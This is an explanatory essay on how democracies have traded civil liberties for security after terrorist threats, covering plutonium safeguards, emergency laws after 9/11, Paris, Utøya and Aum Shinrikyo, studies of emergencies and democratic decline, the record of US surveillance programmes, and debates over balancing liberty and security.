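Power reactors produce plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive waste. In the early 1970s the American nuclear industry planned to separate the plutonium and reuse it as fuel. Lorries would have carried material suitable for bombs between commercial plants. Ayres (1975) argued in *Policing Plutonium* that protecting this material would affect people far outside the industry.

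Ayres expected the government to investigate the politics and private lives of thousands of workers. It would send informers into radical groups and tap telephones, and judges would do little to resist. They had refused none of 816 wiretap applications in 1971 and five of 860 in 1972. If plutonium went missing, police might search a whole city building by building, because well-wrapped plutonium is hard to detect from a distance, and the government might declare martial law. Each step would seem reasonable at the time, since no judge would want to be responsible for a nuclear explosion. One plant in Oklahoma was already giving workers lie detector tests and asking them whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had had an affair with a colleague.

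A British royal commission chaired by the physicist Brian Flowers also feared, in 1976, that surveillance would grow gradually as plutonium became more common. It thought that after one serious incident, the country might have to accept measures it would once have found intolerable, because by then it would depend on plutonium for its electricity.

The United States never tested Ayres's forecast. Presidents Ford and Carter halted commercial plutonium separation in 1976 and 1977, mainly because they feared that other countries would use the same technology to make bombs. But France went ahead. Its plant at La Hague separates roughly ten tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for more than a thousand bombs, and lorries take it about 1,000 kilometres to a fuel factory in the south. Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes, the largest civilian stock in the world, before it stopped separating plutonium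 in 2022. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes and keeps most of it in Britain and France.

Some of what the critics feared did happen. These countries vet their nuclear workers. Britain armed its nuclear police in 1976 and later let them operate up to five kilometres from a site. France made the details of plutonium shipments a defence secret. West German intelligence officers bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a manager in the country's plutonium reactor programme, because they wrongly suspected him of helping terrorists. He lost his job. The magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in 1977, and the scandal contributed to the interior minister's resignation.

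But no government searched a city or declared martial law over plutonium, and all these countries kept free elections. Britain and France greatly expanded surveillance of the public in later decades, but in response to crime and to terrorists with guns and homemade bombs. The critics were largely right about people who worked with plutonium and wrong about everybody else, probably because the material stayed in a few guarded places and the state could concentrate on the people who entered them. The most frightening part of Ayres's forecast, the hunt for missing plutonium, is still untested because no such theft has come to light.

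### Four countries after an attack

After September 11, the American government detained 762 foreigners on immigration charges while investigating the attacks, and the FBI took an average of 80 days to clear them. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks, making it easier for the government to search homes, tap telephones and collect records. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

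The worst abuses did not depend on the Patriot Act. President Bush secretly authorised wiretapping without warrants, the CIA tortured prisoners, and the military held about 780 men at Guantánamo Bay, most of them without charge. Journalists revealed the wiretapping in 2005. The Supreme Court gave the Guantánamo prisoners the right to challenge their detention in 2008, and President Obama banned torture in 2009. Fifteen men were still at Guantánamo in January 2025. Expiry dates, which Ackerman relied on, do little to limit powers that a president takes in secret.

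France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, when gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Officials could now search homes and put people under house arrest without asking a judge. Over the next two years they carried out more than 4,000 searches and confined several hundred people to their homes. Some of those confined were climate activists with no link to terrorism, whom officials put under house arrest before a United Nations conference in Paris. Amnesty International also counted 639 orders that kept particular people away from demonstrations, mostly protests against a labour law.

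On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. It ended in November 2017, when a new law gave officials milder versions of several emergency powers and required a judge's approval for searches. These powers were due to expire in 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

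Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, a larger share of the population than the September 11 attacks killed in the United States. Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg promised more democracy and openness. The government declared no state of emergency, and an ordinary court tried Breivik in public. An official inquiry blamed the authorities for failing to carry out security plans they already had, such as closing the street where he parked his bomb. Parliament later made it a crime for someone acting alone to prepare a terrorist attack and banned many semi-automatic rifles.

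After Aum Shinrikyo's attack in 1995, Japanese police arrested hundreds of its members, many of them for trivial offences, and parliament banned the possession of sarin within about a month. The government also asked an independent commission to outlaw the cult under a 1952 law against subversion, but the commission refused in 1997 because it did not think the cult still posed a clear danger. A 1999 law instead lets officials inspect the premises of groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. Officials must justify the surveillance again every three years, and they have repeatedly done so for Aum's successors.

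All four countries continued to hold elections and kept some of the new laws. The death toll does not explain how far each country expanded its security powers. Norway's attacker had acted alone and was in custody within hours, while France faced a network that had struck before and might strike again. Ackerman's fear that each new attack would bring harsher laws fits France better than the other three.

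Bolleyer's *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?* (2019) found that legal limits on civil liberties had generally grown in five Western countries, but by very different amounts. Douglas's *Law, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Terrorism* compared the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and found that attacks create pressure for a quick response, which often gives national governments more power.

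### States of emergency and democratic decline

Statistical studies cover many more countries, including some that were never very free. In *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (2010), Axel Dreher, Martin Gassebner and Lars-H. Siemers followed 111 countries from 1973 to 2002. Where terrorism increased, governments became somewhat more likely to imprison opponents, torture people and kill them without trial. The study found no effect on rights such as free speech and voting. James Piazza and James Igoe Walsh, in *Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (2009), found that attacks led to more killings and disappearances but had no clear effect on torture or political imprisonment. The studies disagree about which abuses increase, but in both, terrorism harmed suspects more than it harmed political freedom.

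States of emergency have a stronger association with the decline of democracy itself. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the political scientists Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) raised the figure to 75 per cent. Lührmann and Rooney used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, which showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They also accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, according to their summary in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

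An increase of 75 per cent is large, but the starting risk is small. If a democracy normally has a 2 per cent chance of starting to erode in any year, the chance under a state of emergency would be 3.5 per cent. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. But when democracies did decline substantially during an emergency, they seldom recovered in time. In the earlier version of the study, 86 per cent of those declines ended in the collapse of democracy.

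These figures do not show that emergencies cause the decline. A country in serious trouble may be more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy, just as a serious illness can cause both a fever and death. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever in their paper's original title, and described them as a symptom that might also speed the decline.

*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examines 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, along with the members of the Organization of Islamic Countries. Governments became substantially more repressive after declaring an emergency, and countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. The second finding may mean that emergency powers do little to stop terrorists, or that governments keep those powers longest where the threat is worst.

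Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, compared different kinds of emergency in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. This suggests that extra powers alone are not enough to ruin a democracy, and that it matters more whether a leader can point to an enemy at home. Peltz also found abuse less likely where the highest court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

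### Whether emergencies are a cause or an excuse

In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* (2018), Aziz Huq doubts that emergency powers are the main way that terrorism leads to the loss of democracy. In the most famous case, President Hindenburg suspended key articles of the German constitution the day after a fire destroyed the parliament building in February 1933, and the Nazis used the decree to crush their opponents. But the Nazis already meant to do this, and some historians believe that they set the fire themselves. In Turkey, President Erdoğan had removed opponents from their posts before the failed coup of 2016. Huq concludes that leaders like these would probably have abandoned democracy sooner or later.

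Events in Hungary and India support Huq's view that such leaders do not need a dramatic emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid slide towards autocracy to 2010, when Viktor Orbán took office. It describes a long series of presidential orders in India as amounting to undeclared rule by decree.

An excuse can still affect what a leader achieves. After the coup attempt, the Turkish government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. It could hardly have acted so quickly in normal times. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, Erdoğan won a referendum that greatly increased his powers, with about 51 per cent of the vote. With a margin that small, silencing critics could have decided the result. A leader's intent and opportunity can both be causes, and laws have more influence over the opportunity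 than the intent.

Huq is more worried about two slower processes. First, a government under threat may build agencies and surveillance systems that a later leader can turn against opponents. Officials may wait for the right moment to ask for them. After failing to get access to encrypted messages, a senior American intelligence lawyer privately advised colleagues to wait for an attack in which encryption hindered the police. Second, terrorism can help populist politicians who claim that they alone represent the people and that opposition is illegitimate. Huq cites European research in which fear about security predicted support for populist parties, although it was only one of several influences.

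Uruguay shows how the first of these processes can end. It had been one of South America's most stable democracies when an urban guerrilla group, the Tupamaros, began kidnapping and killing people in the 1960s. The group killed only dozens of people, but the president put the army in charge of defeating it, and the army had largely done so by the end of 1972. In June 1973, although the threat that justified the army's powers was largely gone, the president and the army closed parliament. Civilian rule did not return until 1985. Terrorism was not the only cause, because economic decline had also weakened the government.

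In Peru, where the Shining Path guerrillas were killing thousands, President Fujimori closed the congress in 1992 with the army's support. Polls showed that most Peruvians approved. The examples of America, France, Norway and Japan offer only limited reassurance, because those countries were richer than Uruguay and Peru and had armies firmly under civilian control.

### What surveillance achieved

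Soon after September 11, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It gathered the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. The public learned the details in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a secret court order. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, then examined what the programme had achieved.

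In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

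Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a system that left the records with the telephone companies. The new system cost about $100 million over four years. According to the board, it twice gave the FBI information the bureau did not already have, and one of those leads resulted in an investigation. The public gave up privacy for this kind of surveillance and got almost no protection in return.

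Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a much better record. It lets agencies collect the messages of particular foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. In 2014 the board reviewed about 50 counterterrorism cases in which the government had used it. In about 30 of them, the government had first learned of a terrorist or plot from the information collected. About 15 of the cases had some connection to the United States. The comparison favours watching chosen targets over collecting everybody's records, as we would expect from the earlier calculation about false alarms.

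The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). This shows that officials use it heavily, but the figure does not measure how many attacks it prevents, because the briefing covers foreign governments and wars as well as terrorism.

Even surveillance targeted at foreigners collects many Americans' messages, because the foreigners write to them. The FBI searched the collected messages for information about protesters, people suspected of taking part in the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A court found that many of these searches broke the rules. In 2023 the oversight board again judged the programme valuable, but it recommended, by three votes to two, that a court approve the FBI's access to the results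 of searches about Americans. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 by a vote of 212 to 212. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving too few to issue reports of this kind.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance it authorized continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and such approvals remain valid after the law expires. Once the approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

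In November, Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing to restore the power before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed it. Privacy campaigners quoted in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) accused them of ignoring the voters. An expiry date at least forces this argument to take place in public, whereas the collection of telephone records was not publicly debated until Snowden revealed it.

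### How long fear lasts

In 1997, 29 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The figure rose to 55 per cent just after September 11, then fell a little over halfway back, to 40 per cent, by 2011. Congress passed the Patriot Act when fear was near its peak and made most of its temporary sections permanent before the fear had faded.

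People react to threat in different ways. Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks for *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties, but those who distrusted the government were less willing to do so. In Norway, Dag Wollebæk and colleagues found in *After Utøya* (2012) that people trusted one another and their institutions more after Breivik's attack than before it. Fear can therefore unite a country without making it less free, at least when leaders do not exploit that fear.

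Experiments show that support for trading liberty for safety also depends on whose liberty is at stake. For *Whose Rights?* (2013), Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza asked randomly chosen groups of Americans about the same security measures but varied who would be subject to them. Support was higher when the targets were foreigners than when they were American citizens. When people tell a survey that they would give up "some liberties" for safety, they may therefore mean other people's liberties.

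In the largest study of this kind, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many were willing to give up rights to protect public health, especially those worried about catching the disease, and new information changed their answers. Their willingness declined gradually during the pandemic, then levelled off. An engineered epidemic could have a similar effect, but people might be less patient if they believed that the person responsible was still free and planning another.

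### The dispute over balance

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, both law professors, think governments balance security and liberty tolerably well. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that a competent government will already have adopted the measures that improve security without reducing liberty, so any further gain in one must reduce the other. They think it makes sense to accept less liberty when a threat grows and more when it passes. They acknowledge that officials make mistakes, but they want courts to defer to the government in an emergency because judges know less about the danger.

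They also reject the idea that government powers only ever accumulate. American history partly supports them. The government released its prisoners after the Civil War and both world wars, and Americans had much stronger legal protection in 2000 than in 1945. The government also ended its bulk collection of telephone records, and the last temporary sections of the Patriot Act lapsed.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that "balance" is the right image. His paper *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003) points out that the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain security. The 762 detainees after September 11 were all foreigners, and the majority who felt safer gave up very little. Waldron also argues that a right should not shrink merely because respecting it has become more burdensome, since rights exist to protect people when others would benefit from ignoring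 them. Giving the state more power creates a danger from the state itself. Before anyone weighs liberty against security, Waldron wants evidence that the loss of liberty will produce security, and not only the satisfaction of seeing something done.

The telephone records are strong evidence for Waldron's last point. If governments were as competent as Posner and Vermeule suppose, they would not have spent more than a decade running a programme that achieved almost nothing. The failure was exposed by a leak, an independent board and a federal appeals court, which ruled in 2015 that the collection was illegal. Deference would not have exposed it. Section 702 is better evidence for Posner and Vermeule, because it seems to provide some security with some loss of privacy, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable.

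Waldron's argument about who bears the burden of security measures becomes weaker as the possible harm grows. A contagious disease that killed millions would kill members of minorities too, perhaps at a higher rate, so they would also gain from preventing it. It would still be unfair to impose the whole burden of prevention on them, and the demand for evidence matters even more when a government asks for greater powers.

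### Attacks on a larger scale

No democracy has faced repeated attacks that each killed many thousands of people. September 11 killed about one American in 100,000. An attack that killed a million Americans would kill about one in 340. Nobody can predict from much smaller attacks what an attack that size would do to a country, especially if people expected another one the following month.

Northern Ireland offers some evidence of what years of violence do to a democracy. About 3,500 people died in the conflict there between the late 1960s and 1998, in a population of about 1.5 million. The same share of Americans today would be almost 800,000 people. Britain imprisoned nearly 2,000 people without trial, abolished juries for many terrorism cases and, in 1972, suspended Northern Ireland's own parliament. Days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in 1974, Parliament passed a temporary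 antiterrorism law, which lasted until a permanent one replaced it in 2001. British democracy survived, but Northern Ireland, where most of the violence took place, lost its self-government for most of three decades.

Britain also survived the German bombing of 1940 and 1941, which killed about 43,000 civilians in eight months. The government interned more than 20,000 foreigners, many of them Jewish refugees from the Nazis. Parliament kept sitting but put off the general election until 1945, when voters removed Winston Churchill and his party from office. This precedent is encouraging because the government gave back most of its enormous emergency powers. But the British knew who was bombing them and their war had a clear end, advantages that a country under attack from unidentified people with engineered viruses would not have.
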